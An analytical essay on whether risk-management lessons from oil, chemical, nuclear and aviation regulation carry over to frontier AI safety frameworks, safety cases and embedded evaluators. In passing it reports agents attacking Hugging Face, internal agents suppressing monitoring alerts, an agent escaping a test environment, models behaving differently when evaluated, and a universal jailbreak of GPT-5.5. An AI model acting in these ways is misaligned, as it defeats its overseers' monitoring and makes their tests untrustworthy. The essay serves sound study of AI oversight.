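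A review of five companies' frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025 found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or set out a process for estimating the remaining risk. Several treated a test result as the limit of what a model could do, when it is only a lower bound. A model that can't write working malware today may be able to after further training. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough, which is a weak reason to leave out a hazard. Oil companies, by contrast, investigate incidents and near misses to identify and document unknown risks, and managers must then either plan against each documented risk or sign to accept it.

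*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds similar gaps and proposes filling them with methods from aviation and nuclear power. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, for example no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then estimate which hacking tasks a model would have to complete for the risk to reach that level, and how well safeguards would have to work to bring it back down. If a model can do the tasks and the safeguards fall short, development stops until the safeguards improve. Campos and colleagues concede that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice a developer would often have to limit what its models can do.

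This is a much better plan than a list of worries, but it depends heavily on the experts' estimates. The FAA sets an even stricter target for aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Nobody can observe that rate for a new design, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent sensors fails on one in 100,000 one-hour flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion flights. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Experience would also be slow to correct a bad estimate. If the true chance of an attack were 10 percent a year, there would still be about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one.

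Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, goes further, arguing in a report that risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes nobody can forecast. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* summarises the report. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses of AI.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for a regulator to set the right precautions in advance. They argue that management-based regulation is most valuable where harms are hard to define, and may be the only practical option there, because it makes the firm define them. They give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona one night in 2018. The software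 detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

Process safety was once immature too. When the Toulouse factory exploded in 2001, specialists still thought stored ammonium nitrate was very unlikely to detonate. But the parallel is only partly reassuring, because a chemical engineer who overlooked a leak could usually calculate its effects once somebody mentioned it, whereas AI developers often know neither what could go wrong nor how to calculate the effects. Coglianese and Crum therefore make a good case for requiring developers to look for hazards. They also cite the fall in toxic releases under state planning laws, but that is weak evidence about hazards nobody can measure.

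### Safety cases for AI

A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says developers need both. For example, a framework may say that a model needs no extra safeguards if it fails certain tests. The safety case would then have to explain why failing them means the model is safe.

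Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety argument for a model that anyone can use online. They define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. They argue that the model could not do this even if it tried, because tests show that it has not crossed "red lines" for dangerous abilities, which experts choose. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

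Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work in other industries, although practitioners mostly believe they do. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed only the last step of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a manufacturer could not prove it safe just by saying that the test planes did not crash. AI safety cases, however, mostly rest on tests of the finished model that found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues want the argument for safety to start before training, when a developer can still change the training to limit, for example, what the model knows about weapons. Otherwise they fear "paper safety",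 in which the document only confirms a decision the company has already made.

Developers could correct most of this by borrowing more of the method, but they would still have trouble predicting the effects of their design choices. An aircraft engineer knows fairly well what a thicker spar will do, while a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data has to test the finished model to find out whether it worked. For now, an AI safety case has to rely on final tests more than an aerospace engineer would like.

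### Whether a plan can keep up

American chemical plants and British offshore operators review their safety plans every five years, but AI developers can release new models within months of each other. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. A developer that released a major model every three months would release 20 between reviews. International risk standards are on the same five-year schedule. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years.

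But in the older industries, scheduled reviews are mostly a backstop. A chemical plant must also study the risks of any modification before making it. Buhl and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in their sketch of a safety case, which allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case. Campos and colleagues add that a developer can do most of the slow work, including setting the thresholds, before the final training run.

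Other fields also deal with fast-moving risks. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends copying banks. Because banks can lose millions in seconds, they assign each type of risk to a named person, who must keep up with new threats. Firms that write cybersecurity plans also have to account for criminals who change their methods. A firm can usually change its own plan faster than officials can change the law that requires it.

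The speed objection is therefore weaker than it looks, but it still partly applies to reviews triggered by new abilities. A refinery knows when to review a pipe change because it decides to make the change, whereas a developer may learn only through testing that training has given a model a new ability. If the tests miss the ability, the review will come too late.

### Learning from accidents

Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and prevent the next one. Collman and colleagues note that a bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, but the worst AI accident might be too destructive to learn from afterward. An AI developer that waits for a catastrophe to expose the faults in its safety plan may therefore have no chance to correct them.

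Safety engineers reply that disasters usually give warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says a key belief of the field is that people can often anticipate and avoid catastrophes if they learn from near misses. AI had few public near misses until 2026. OpenAI called its agents' July attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California's attorney general counts dozens of other incidents.

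Outsiders have started to study these events much as investigators study accidents. METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack, and by October METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and examining whether training encouraged the behaviour.

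Near misses are useful mainly for understanding accidents with similar causes. BP's falling rate of slips and cuts was no guide to its risk of explosions. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, developers can learn a lot about weak containment and monitoring, but very little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The number of near misses also depends on what a company calls an incident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews a proposal for developers to decide in advance which events they must report, so that they can't quietly narrow the definition after an embarrassing event.

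With those limits, the comparison is stronger than it would have been a year earlier, because there is now a series of smaller AI failures to learn from, if companies report them.

### A hazard that can be copied

Ammonia stays in its tank unless something goes wrong, and a company can recall unsafe liverwurst, but some AI developers release models that anyone can download and run. They do this by publishing the "weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, users can easily remove the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can take it back after release. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model in December 2025 and reported no safety testing for it. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates widely, although it was withdrawn after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse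 material.

Hatz's review also notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Many of the strongest powers in the older laws work after the hazard exists. European authorities can close a chemical plant, and USDA can withdraw its inspectors from a meat plant. Neither power has a useful equivalent once weights are on thousands of private computers, so the precautions have to come before release.

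A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, especially to speed up AI research. CBS News reported that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press. A plan that applies only from release would not cover either event.

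Stix and colleagues studied several safety-critical industries, concentrating on the three they considered most like AI: dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which can also spread quickly and do irreversible harm. A laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen has to control who handles it even if the laboratory never sells anything. For AI, they recommend similar limits on which employees and systems may use a new model, along with checks before internal use and a board to oversee that use. This is a convincing reply for models that stay inside a company, but if the company publishes a model's weights, these measures would help only until publication.

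### Tests that the hazard can recognise

A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching, but some AI models can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently. A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves when tested. Collman and colleagues note that risk assessors in mature industries do not face a system that can subvert the assessment. The problem may grow, because models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to OpenAI research cited in California's complaint.

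Cars have also behaved differently under test. In 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring cars on the road, and European regulators later added road tests. AI evaluators can likewise check how a model behaves in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so regulators could punish the company and deter others. An AI model might behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending it, and the company could then file a false safety plan in good faith.

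AI Frontiers recommends learning from cybersecurity, where defenders expect an opponent to look for the gap in any single check. The lesson is to combine several kinds of evidence. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let outside assessors work inside the company, and one of them, Apollo Research, will examine training records, safety tests and the company's internal use of its models. If all three support the same conclusion, that is much stronger evidence than a clean test result alone, though a capable enough model might mislead the assessors in more than one of them.

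The comparison seems weakest on repeat testing. In Gujarat, engineers caught dishonest auditors by measuring the same chimneys again. But if an AI model recognises a test, repeating it may just produce the same misleading answer.

### Inspecting the work and stopping it

The frontier AI laws cover only a handful of companies. On numbers alone, AI should therefore be easier to supervise than chemicals, but officials lack access and authority.

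In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found, in six hours, a "universal jailbreak", a way to get round them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The final safeguards may well have been sound, but OpenAI did not have to wait for official acceptance, as a British offshore operator does, or even listen to the institute.

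The assessors who started at OpenAI in November come closer to proper inspection. Apollo is sending six people for four months. If each works 1,500 hours a year, that is about 3,000 hours in total, nearly three times what HSE allows for assessing a novel production vessel. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

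The evaluators' access is narrower than the hours suggest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Workers on Piper Alpha would probably have said less about the permit system if a manager had been listening. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

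Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. British offshore operators also choose their own verifiers, but HSE can still refuse an operator's safety case, whereas neither Accenture nor Apollo can refuse a release.

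Legislators could fix most of this for companies in their jurisdiction. Coglianese and Crum, among the strongest supporters of flexible rules for AI, say that without continuing oversight, firms will "go through the motions." They would consider requiring official approval of a firm's plan in some cases. Developers abroad are a harder problem, because California can't send inspectors to a company like DeepSeek.

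### Which lessons carry over

A comparison can be useful even where it fails, for example by showing that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that many did not depend on the two being alike. The works on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic about adapting proven methods, but Hatz may have missed some sceptics because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear field.

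| Lesson from the older industries | How it fares for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the firm look for its own hazards | Survives | The developer still knows more than the state |
| Give officials the firm's list of known faults and near misses | Survives | Incidents now exist, and few firms have to report them |
| Have someone independent check practice | Survives | The obstacles are legal and commercial |
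| Review the plan at fixed intervals | Survives with changes | New abilities must also trigger a review |
| Require a safety case before operation | Survives with changes | It must cover training and internal use, and admit what nobody can measure |
| Test the hazard directly | Survives with changes | One kind of test is not enough if the model can recognise it |
| Show that the risk of catastrophe is below a number | Fails for now | The estimates rest mostly on judgment |
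| Let major accidents correct the plan | Fails for the worst harms | There may be no second attempt |
| Recall the product or close the site | Fails for published weights | Copies remain |

The lessons that don't carry over to AI mostly concern the most severe harms, and people disagree about what follows from that. Coglianese and Crum would still require a plan, because it makes the firm look for dangers that no regulator could list. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk and halt if it exceeds the expected benefits, and they suspect that an honest estimate would already require a halt. Offshore oil is a precedent for putting the burden of proof on the developer. The owner that withdrew its drilling rig's safety case had to keep the rig out of British waters, although nobody had proved it unsafe.
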